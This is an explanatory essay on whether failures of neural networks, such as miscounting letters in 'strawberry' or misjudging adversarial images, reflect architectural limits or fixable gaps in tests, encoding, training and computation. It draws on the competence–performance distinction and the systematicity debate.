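# Architectural limit or fixable gap: what the failures of neural networks show about their abilities

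## What competence and performance mean, and where a network's failure can come from

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. Current language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a network design called the transformer. They write software and answer questions on most subjects, but they have also failed at tasks a schoolchild can do, such as counting the letters in a word. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. Some take them as evidence that the design lacks an ability that more training of the same kind will never supply. Others attribute them to a badly made test, too little room to work out the answer, or a gap in the training data that developers can fill.

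Linguists and psychologists met the same problem in people and animals long before, and the terms of the dispute come from them.

### Knowing and doing

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. His theory described an idealized speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speakers do have such lapses, and their ordinary talk is full of false starts and changes of plan, but we don't take these as evidence that they don't know the language.

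Chomsky's more interesting evidence was a kind of sentence that almost everyone struggles to understand, such as one containing the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky counted the phrase as grammatical because it follows the same rules of English as easy phrases do. But he called it unacceptable, meaning that listeners cannot understand it immediately without pencil and paper, and he attributed the difficulty largely to limits on memory.

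Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines and illustrated it with two cases that both look like failures from outside. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, but something got in the way. An English speaker who hears Mandarin and understands nothing lacks the knowledge itself.

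Developmental psychologists distinguish a lack of competence from a failure of performance by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their favorite toys with no sign of concern about gravity. They may not expect unsupported things to fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed infants a puppet show instead, in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, and measured how long they looked at each. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

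The same method can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not start talking, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English sounds. One project therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far below that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar that lets signers build new sentences. Because signing does not require speech, Firestone thinks it safer, though he does not say certain, to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. His rules for making such comparisons fair to machines belong with the view that many failures are faults of the test.

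A system can also succeed at a task without being competent at it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare a student who passes by cheating with a well-prepared student who fails from nerves. They define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", to avoid a dispute about whether a machine can know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is anything that causes a failure without being part of the ability under test, such as the student's nerves.

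Although failures can mislead in all these ways, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a reason to study them in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). He argued that a system's inner properties "show through" when it is pushed past its limits. In normal use, one sound bridge is much like another, a level surface for vehicles, but overloading a bridge reveals the properties of its materials. Similarly, when an electric motor reverses as quickly as the machine around it requires, an observer learns only what the machine requires. The observer learns about the motor itself only when the required reversal is quicker than the motor can manage.

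Overloading a bridge reveals the part that gave way, which may not be the part under suspicion. Simon himself limits the lesson to the aspects of the structure that did most to limit performance. The load also has to reach the bridge. If a broken traffic light stops the trucks before they get there, the steel remains untested. Similarly, we can't say which part of a language model gave way unless we know what its parts are.

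### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. Most language models do this with byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method learns its pieces from how frequent they are. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size (about 100,000 for GPT-4). Common words usually end up as one token and rarer words as several.

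Each token has an identification number, which the network uses to look up a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The largest experimental model in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) has 25 layers and 1,536 numbers in each list. In each layer, attention computes how much weight to give each earlier position in the text, for every position, and mixes in information according to those weights. A second component then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one.

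That whole run is a forward pass, and it produces one token. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, each pass can perform only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Boman (2026) explains in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that this helps because each written token becomes part of the input to later passes, giving the model both extra steps and somewhere to keep partial results.

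Training has two phases. In pretraining, the network processes enormous amounts of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how each weight affected the penalty and adjusts the weight slightly to lower the total. In post-training, developers train the network further on narrower material. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, Millière and Rathkopf say this phase typically includes curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

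### Seven places where a failure can arise

A wrong answer can have its origin anywhere along this path, or in the test itself.

- The test. The question or the scoring may demand something besides the ability in question. It may also let a system pass without the ability.
- The input encoding. The network receives tokens or image patches, and some detail that is obvious to a person may be hard to recover from them.
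- The computation allowed. A model that must answer at once has one forward pass before its first word. The same model with a chain of thought may have thousands.
- The training data. The examples that would teach the task may be rare, missing or misleading.
- The training objective. Whatever quantity training improves may give no credit for the behavior, or equal credit for a cheap substitute.
- The optimization. Some setting of the weights may solve the task and score well on the objective, and gradient descent, which starts from random weights and moves in small steps, may still never reach it. This is a learning barrier.
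- The architecture. No setting of the weights solves the task under the stated conditions of use.

A network with good weights can still give wrong answers if the test is bad or it has too little computation. Failures can also come from the weights themselves, which depend on the training data, the objective and the optimization. Calling a failure an architectural limit means claiming that no possible setting of the weights would avoid it. This is by far the strongest of these claims, and one trained model's failure is weak evidence for it.

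In Firestone's examples, the English speaker and Nim both lack competence, but for different reasons. The English speaker lacks competence in Mandarin because of too little exposure, not because a human brain can't learn it. Nim had a good deal of exposure and still did not learn, so only his case looks anything like an architectural limit. Even a convincing demonstration that a network lacks some ability therefore leaves open whether the design is the cause.

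The word "limit" also means nothing until someone says what is held fixed. People cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in ten seconds without paper, but most can with paper and a few minutes. According to Boman, the corresponding results for transformers depend on the numerical precision, the number of layers, the form of attention, the position encoding, the length of the text and the number of intermediate tokens the network may write. Proofs that transformers can compute anything computable and proofs that they cannot handle certain simple patterns can both be right, because they assume different conditions.

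A claim about what a system can do must also specify what the system includes. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code around it that builds prompts, runs tools and feeds the results back. A model that miscounts letters may be able to write a one-line program that counts them, and a harness will run it. Whether the system can count letters then depends on whether the harness is part of the system.

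Boman proposes connecting a failure to a stage by measuring the error rate, changing only that stage, and measuring again. If the error rate falls, the failure is sensitive to that stage. This does not show that the stage is the only cause, because the stages interact and a change early in the process alters everything after it.

### The letters in "strawberry"

For a couple of years, the best-known failure of language models was saying that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. This is a good example to work through using the list, partly because the popular explanation is about half right.

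That explanation is the encoding. Rabe and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three identification numbers and no letters. The network can't work out from the number for "berry" that the token contains two r's, so it has to learn each token's spelling from its training text. It has to learn many such spellings for a single word, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket can change how the word splits. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens across a handful of these variants. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical defense of attributing some mental states to language models, concludes that the failure is closer to a limit of perception than of thought.

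But the tokens do not destroy the information. Boman gives a short proof that letter counts add up across tokens, which for this word amounts to

r("strawberry") = r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. Tokens therefore don't make counting impossible for a word of this length. Counting this way takes two steps, since the network must have the count for each token and then combine the counts.

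Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, changing only the encoding. In one model of each pair, they mixed information about the first 16 bytes of every token's spelling (for English, roughly its first 16 letters) into its embedding. Asked to complete a sentence about the number of r's in "strawberry", the larger ordinary model answered 2 and its partner answered 3. On 2,450 counting questions about other words, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. So the encoding matters, but even with the spelling supplied, the model got nearly three in four questions wrong. These were small models with little training that did badly at most tasks, so their remaining errors may be weak evidence about larger ones. However, on *CharBench* (2025), a test of character-level tasks on which models averaged 50.3%, counting accuracy was more closely related to the number of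 times the letter occurred than to anything about how the word split into tokens, as one would expect if adding up the letters is a large part of the difficulty.

The computation allowed makes a large difference. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, made open models of 2 to 9 billion weights give the count as the very next token, in one forward pass. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, and most models scored close to the 33% that blind guessing would earn. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything. Compare *SyntaxBench* (2026), where the open model gpt-oss-20b could reason in writing first. Among its usable answers on 200 random strings the average error was 0.00 with no spread, which means that essentially every count was right. On 200 English words the average error was 0.07, with a spread of 0.74, so it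 still missed some. (These are different models as well as different conditions, so the gap is not all due to the writing.)

Datta and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct count from the network's internal numbers. At the last token of the word, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including in cases where the model went on to answer wrongly. The final layers then shifted probability toward the default answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right count and suppress it.

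Datta and colleagues built their probe data by taking equal numbers of words for each count. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) began with a similar design and found that it allowed shortcuts. A letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word, so a word's length hints at the count, and about half of the examples with three occurrences were about the letter e. Shortcuts like these were enough to score 0.61 without any counting, and the information inside the models scored higher in only 2 of 16 cases. After a redesign removed most of the shortcuts, the score possible without counting fell to 0.404, and 14 of the 16 models exceeded it, by at most 0.259. The models do seem to contain information about letter counts, but the 80% probably overstates how much.

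Measured competence also depends on which part of a response is graded. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each under two reasoning settings, using "raspberry", three invented words and a word without the target letter. It graded only the final answer, because the models routinely numbered the letters correctly in their written reasoning and then gave a wrong total. Grading the reasoning instead would have shown more competence.

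The failure could come from the weights themselves. People seldom write down how many r's a word contains, so the training data include few examples, and the pretraining objective rewards correct letter counts only in those few places. When the true count is hard to compute, always answering "1" keeps the penalty low, since most letters in an English word occur once. That would explain the Qwen and Gemma pattern, although Datta and colleagues did not test it. They also did not try further training, which would be needed to distinguish too little data from an optimization problem. They call the failure structural, but they found it in particular learned weights, and Boman's sum indicates that other weights in the same architecture could do better. Of the seven sources, the architecture has the least evidence behind it here.

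By November 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. But Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants, such as a misspelled "strawberry" or a made-up word, that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. In January 2026 they added screenshots suggesting that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question directly. If so, the models can answer that question correctly without the underlying competence, and the variants are the better test.

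Such failures still occur. In September 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode repeatedly said that "seventeen" has three e's, just after spelling it with four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the voice had identified itself as GPT-6, but that according to an OpenAI employee it was running an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can hand hard questions to a stronger one but did not do so here. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026. But if gpt-oss-20b, a small model by current standards, gets nearly every count right when it can write out its reasoning, it would be surprising if much larger reasoning models could not. Answers that a model gives immediately, without writing out any steps, are the ones that deserve distrust.

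## The view that failures show what the architecture lacks

One model's failure is weak evidence of a flaw in its design. The evidence is stronger when models from different companies and of different sizes keep failing in the same way, and stronger still if someone can name a mechanism that the design lacks and show that its absence would produce those failures. Similarly, if one car's brakes fail, the cause may just be poor maintenance. But if every car of the same type loses its brakes on long descents, and the drawings show no way for the brakes to shed heat, the design is probably at fault and better maintenance won't help.

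Critics of neural networks argued this way long before language models existed. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain simple networks could not compute some easy patterns. But the version of the argument that still shapes the dispute was originally about the human mind.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to one another. They defended the classical theory that the mind works more like a computer program, operating on symbols that have parts.

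Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the fact that mental abilities come in related groups, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and no native speaker of English can say one but not the other. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book lacks this systematicity, because knowing one phrase doesn't help with the next.

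The classical theory explains this easily. The thought that John loves the girl has parts that stand for John, for loving and for the girl, and its meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement. The reverse thought needs the same parts and the same way of combining them, so a mind that can think one can also think the other. Likewise, a process that infers "P" from "P and Q" using only the sentence's form will work whatever P and Q are.

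In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, by contrast, a single unit could stand for a whole proposition, such as "John loves the girl". They accepted that someone could build a network that also had a unit for "the girl loves John". But they objected that someone could just as easily build one without it, so the theory doesn't explain why we never meet people who can think the first thought but not the second. In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that if systematicity is a law about minds, a theory must show why minds have to be systematic, not just that a network can be.

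Systematicity can be observed in ordinary people with ordinary memories. The more familiar argument, that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, relies on Chomsky's idealized speaker with no limits on memory, because nobody actually understands an unlimited number. A connectionist could reject that idealization.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of network units, it is no longer an alternative to the classical theory, only an account of the hardware.

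### The connectionist reply

Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly assumed that connectionists do without structured representations. Several connectionists had already tried to build such representations into networks.

Paul Smolensky's method shows how this can work. It represents each role in a sentence, and each filler that can occupy a role, as a list of numbers. For "John loves the girl", suppose the lover's role is (1, 0), the role of the one loved is (0, 1), John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1). Multiplying every entry of each filler by every entry of its role, and adding the two results, gives a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Its first column is John and its second is the girl. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) recovers John as the lover, and exchanging the columns gives "the girl loves John".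 No single unit stands for the whole proposition, and the same operations handle both sentences.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a designer had chosen to wire the network that way and could have chosen otherwise. Several more models followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A symbol system with a rule that "John" may appear only before a verb could express the first thought and not the second.

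Much of this matters less for the question of what a trained network can do than it did to philosophers of mind. A transformer that learned to implement a symbol system would not rival the classical theory, but it would still be systematic. Engineers only need a network that can be systematic, even if its architecture doesn't guarantee it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument therefore doesn't establish an architectural limit. It does show engineers that systematicity may depend on training, and so may appear in some areas and not others.

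Transformers also have more structure built in than the networks of 1988. They use the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs and the same weights at every position. Much of what the network learns about a word in one place is therefore available in another, though this doesn't guarantee systematic behavior.

### Marcus on fixed examples and the unfixed problem

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extended the argument from theories of the mind to networks he trained himself. He told Communications of the ACM that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function", and he traced the point to experiments he published in 1998. In the best known of these, a small network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and so ended in 0. When given 1111, which most people would copy unchanged, the network tended to answer 1110.

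The network failed because each output digit had its own weights, which training corrected only when that digit was wrong. The last digit was 0 in every example, so training set its weights to produce 0, and whatever the network had learned about copying the other digits didn't carry over. The architectural view is strongest in cases like this, where we can predict which inputs the network will fail on from the fact that it lacks a variable that can hold any value.

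Marcus's case against language models is looser. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures in 2020, and the blogger Scott Alexander later pointed out that a newer version passed many of the same tests. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus granted that some failures had gone away but held that the general problem remained. He argued that the systems still lacked cognitive models of the world, meaning internal accounts of what exists and what causes what. He added an example from Davis, who had asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. When told to think step by step, GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow must be born. Marcus attributed the improvement on other questions to larger models being trained on more text about how people use words, so that more questions resembled something in their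 training text.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus described the failures as evidence but did not call them proof. He put the probability that AI would need a new approach at 90%, and that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%.

It is hard to say what would count against Marcus's view. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and added that finding them might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. Almost any system will fail somewhere if clever people search for a day, and so will almost any person. The failure rate on questions that nobody picked for being hard would be better evidence, and Marcus expected glaring errors to become rarer.

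Marcus thinks he has now seen a world model in an AI system. In September 2026, the ARC Prize reported on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out unfamiliar environments. The system kept compact symbolic notes on each environment, such as the level it had reached and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and complained that little is known about how the system works.

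We would need that missing information to judge whether Marcus was right about the architecture. If OpenAI added a new component that builds symbolic models, he was right that the old design needed one. If an ordinary transformer learned to write such models in its chain of thought, he was right that symbols were useful, but the architecture didn't prevent a network from learning to use them. Astra also scored 63% in one setup and 99% with a different harness, so most of the shortfall in the lower score was due to things outside the network rather than an architectural limit.

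In November, Marcus was still criticizing the systems' reliability. He wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that they remain poor at following instructions.

### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) collects cases where a model failed at a task even though its training data seems to have taught it the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, using the same two numbers as a worked example and getting them right. GPT-4o made the same error and could also describe the method.

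Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to three causes acting together. Training gives a number an embedding that averages over all its uses, so "9.11" keeps its associations with dates. The feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each position separately, cannot do exact arithmetic, so it stores patterns instead. Next-token prediction treats an explanation of multiplication and an actual multiplication as unrelated text, so learning one doesn't improve the other.

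The experiments behind this used LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. It continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Zhang also wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, as an equation and as a sentence containing the result. The model's internal representations of the instructions formed one cluster, far from those of the equations and sentences, which were closer to each other.

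The associations with dates are real, but the clusters are weak evidence for separate pathways. An instruction and an equation differ in length and vocabulary, so even a model that could use the instruction would probably represent them differently. To show that the explanation can't guide the calculation, one would have to change the network's internal representation of the explanation and see whether the calculation changed. Some of the other measurements have a simpler explanation. Zhang found "10" much closer to "1" than to "9" and took this as a sign of disordered number representations, but LLaMA 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "10" begins with the token for "1".

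Multiplication is in TC0, roughly the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, but Zhang's theoretical argument places it outside that class and concludes that one forward pass can't do it. Zhang is right that the component he describes can't compute x × y exactly for all real numbers, since its output is made of straight-line pieces. But a model only has to write the correct digits, which a child doing long multiplication gets from a table of one-digit products and a rule for carrying.

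Zhang's other evidence often points to training. One example is the "reversal curse", which resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's pair of sentences. In a test about celebrities, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reversed ones, which gave the mother's name and asked for her son. GPT-4 can express both facts but has trouble recalling one of them, so this isn't quite a failure of systematicity. Zhang calls the cause architectural, yet also says that a system called LoCo-LM overcomes the curse by adding logical constraints to the training objective. If so, the gap is fixable. He also cites a transformer with only 67 million weights that was trained from scratch on clean artificial data and beat models with billions of weights on questions about cause and effect. That result is hard to reconcile with a limit in the architecture, at least for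 that kind of question.

The distinction between explaining a procedure and carrying it out still holds. A model can do the first without reliably doing the second, and so can a person. Zhang limits his conclusions to models without tools or explicit reasoning steps, and he notes that reasoning models solve some puzzles that ordinary models don't.

### How much breadth proves

Zhang's examples cover arithmetic and family relations. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), covers a much wider range. It sorts failures by the kind of reasoning, which can be informal, formal, or embodied (involving a physical environment), and by the kind of failure. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain, robustness issues appear when small changes to a question change the answer, and fundamental failures are broad and "usually intrinsic to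 LLM architectures".

But the survey's own account of causes doesn't fit that last definition very well. For example, it counts cognitive biases as fundamental but traces them to three sources, only one of which is architectural. Models pick up biases from human text, and biased raters reinforce them in post-training. The architectural source is that each position in a transformer can draw only on earlier ones, which favors some orderings of information over others. The survey also attributes weak working memory and poor control of default responses partly to attention and partly to next-token prediction. In the terms used here, many of the failures it calls fundamental could be fixable gaps.

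Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (2026), read the survey as implicitly showing why language models "aren't the right answer". Peiyang Song, one of the survey's authors, was more cautious. He told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'* (2026), that scaling alone probably won't resolve every failure and that progress may require new architectures. But he also listed better robustness training among the possible remedies and said neural networks clearly have a role.

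Some people who built these systems share the worry. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". His view carries weight because he had argued in 2023 that predicting text teaches a network a model of the world. But a fundamental problem need not be architectural, and Mitchell's own explanation is mostly about learning. People act on the world, have bodies and care about what happens, while a language model learns by predicting text. Yann LeCun, who also argues that errors multiply over long answers, said in April that AI needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His best-known objection, which Mitchell quotes, is to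 training on language alone. The critics agree that something is missing but not on what it is. This weakens the case for an architectural limit, because the strongest form of that case depends on naming the mechanism.

A failure shared by many models can't settle whether the architecture is at fault, because the models have much else in common. Most are transformers, but most also learned by predicting tokens in similar web text and then went through similar post-training. Marcus himself complains that AI companies use very similar techniques and datasets. A shared failure can come from shared training, just as millions of English speakers can't understand Mandarin because they haven't learned it, not because of a limit in the human brain. If twenty similarly trained models fail in the same way, they therefore provide much less evidence than twenty independent cases would.

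Bayes' rule shows how little breadth may add:

new odds = old odds × P(same failure everywhere, if the architecture is the cause) / P(same failure everywhere, if shared training is the cause)

If the chance of finding the failure everywhere were 0.95 with an architectural cause and 0.8 without one, finding it everywhere would multiply the odds in favor of architecture by only about 1.2. A widespread failure is unlikely to come from an unlucky training run or one company's bad data, and its recurrence across sizes counts against the models just being too small. This evidence does much less to separate the architecture from the data or the objective, because a larger model trained on the same text can learn the same shortcuts.

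A better test changes one of these while holding the others fixed. Zhang compares systems that differ in both architecture and training. In a study he cites, language models scored between 0 and 49% at working out who is whose uncle, while a Differentiable Logic Machine, a network with logical operations built in, scored 85% despite being 100,000 times smaller. Zhang says this rules out a shortage of training data. But the small network learned from examples of the task, whereas the language models relied on general training and a prompt, so the result can't show whether architecture or training mattered.

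In a fair comparison, researchers would train two networks on the same data, with the same objective and about the same computation, and give only one of them the mechanism. The strawberry experiment that mixed spelling into the embeddings used this design, although it tested the encoding. If only the network with the mechanism succeeded, that would be good evidence that the plain architecture is at a disadvantage. It wouldn't establish an architectural limit, since the plain network might succeed with other data. Researchers would also have to vary the plain network's training widely, and a single success would refute the claim that it can't do the task.

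Researchers can also try to set the weights by hand. If they find weights that work where training always fails, that would point to a learning barrier. If they find none, a proof that none exist would settle the question under the conditions it assumes. Without a proof, the best evidence would be a mechanism that predicts where failures begin. For instance, if a network fails because it has too few layers, the failures should start at a certain number of dependent steps. Adding layers should move that point by a predictable amount, but more training on the same data should not.

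## The view that many failures are faults of the test

We should check whether the test caused a failure before blaming the network's architecture or training. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers often skip this step with language models. Researchers readily suspect that a model passed without having the ability being tested, but they seldom ask whether a model failed despite having it. Psychologists routinely consider both possibilities when they test people.

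### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people and machines fairly. Researchers can give the machine human limits, or give people the machine's limits. Where neither is practical, they can give each a version of the task that suits it. His cases come from image recognition, and most involve convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks find small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones.

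Adversarial images show why it can help to give a machine human limits. These are images altered so that a network misclassifies them, for instance by labeling an orange a power drill. The network receives the exact numbers in the image file, whereas a person sees the image on a screen and through an eye. Because people often can't see the alteration, some researchers concluded that people and networks process images in astonishingly different ways. Firestone notes, however, that some alterations are too small to change what an ordinary screen displays. In those cases the information never reaches the person, so the comparison can't show how the mind would process it.

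In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) passed images through a model of the retina, which blurred them away from the center as the eye does, before giving them to ten networks. They searched for alterations that would make the networks mistake, say, a cat for a dog, and showed the altered images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each.

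People made more mistakes on the altered images. The alterations were large enough to see, so they might just have spoiled the pictures. To check, the researchers also added each alteration upside down, which should spoil a picture about as much. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the altered images than on the originals, and 22 did worse on them than on images with the upside-down alteration. The researchers also showed people pictures of neither animal, such as an airplane altered toward "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the animal the picture had been altered toward more often than expected by chance.

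Not all of this should be credited to the retina, because Elsayed and colleagues checked its contribution only informally. They also made the alterations visible, attacked ten networks at once and gave people little time. With unlimited time, people generally identified the altered images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act and which their networks lacked, may protect people. If so, part of the difference between people and these networks is architectural.

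*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested people under limits similar to a machine's. It used images that look like meaningless patterns but that a network confidently labels "bagel" or "crossword puzzle". The network has to pick a label from a fixed list and can't answer "some gray bars", so the study made people choose from given labels too. In one experiment, 200 people each saw 48 such images and chose between the network's label and a random one taken from the other images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When other participants had to choose among all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

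That last figure is high mostly because of how the researchers counted agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a person who matched the network on just 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing. By that measure, people who couldn't see the images would have scored 45%. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the images.

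Dujmović and colleagues then ran a harder version with ten of the images and four labels for each. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can look like that. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the other labels were random. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels, with all 1,000 available. So the fixed list explains why the network gives these images a label at all, but not its confidence in one particular label, which people didn't share.

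Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for people and machines. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognize the object. The share of people who recognized it fell by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest recognizable crop and a slightly reduced one. On the same crops, the machines' recognition rate fell by only 14 points, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. But the team had found these crops by testing people, so there was no reason to expect the machines to reach their own limit at the same point.

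Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a network choosing the crops. They reduced each photograph until the network gave the correct answer a probability below one half. The average drop at that point was 0.99. This number isn't quite comparable with the human one, because the human number is a share of many people, while a single confident network can go from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in one step. But it does show that the network also has a sudden limit. In another study, crops that a machine had selected produced only a small drop in people. By the reasoning of Ullman's team, that would mean people lack something critical for recognizing objects.

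Fairer testing can also lower our opinion of a machine. Funke and colleagues trained a network to detect whether an image contained a closed outline, and it got 99.95% right, while people got 88%. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the color of the lines, whereas people did just as well with white lines as with black. A second network, which could only use patches 33 pixels wide, still scored close to 90%. Such a small patch can't show whether a large outline closes, so the test had allowed shortcuts.

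### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also go wrong when researchers score other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. In some studies of apes, for instance, the human infant sat in a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzee faced a stranger through a plastic screen. Researchers could overlook this difference because they assumed that human intelligence doesn't depend on that sort of help.

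People also make errors that would look damning in a machine. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that people can't tell Moses from Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small language models often made the same mistake.

Buckner applies the point to the common complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in roughly 12 images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 7,200 views of it from various angles, though we might count them as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so he thinks a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

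This seems partly right, but successive views of one toy are nearly identical and probably teach much less than pictures of thousands of different toys. It also leaves some large gaps. Buckner himself reports that the Go program AlphaGo practiced on more than 100 million games, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life.

### Three ways to hide an ability in a language model

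Millière and Rathkopf make a similar case for language models. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor: demands of the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

Grammar tests provide the clearest example of a task demand. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, we can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and see whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Or we can quote those words in a question and ask which word should come next. To answer, the model has to interpret the question and report something about its own predictions, as well as know the grammar.

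Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with measuring probabilities on six models, ranging from one with 80 million weights to a version of GPT-3.5. One task used 735 pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two sentences, and also asked it which was better, using three different wordings. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best results across this and three other tasks. Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have a competence separate from performance, these probabilities are the natural place to look for it.

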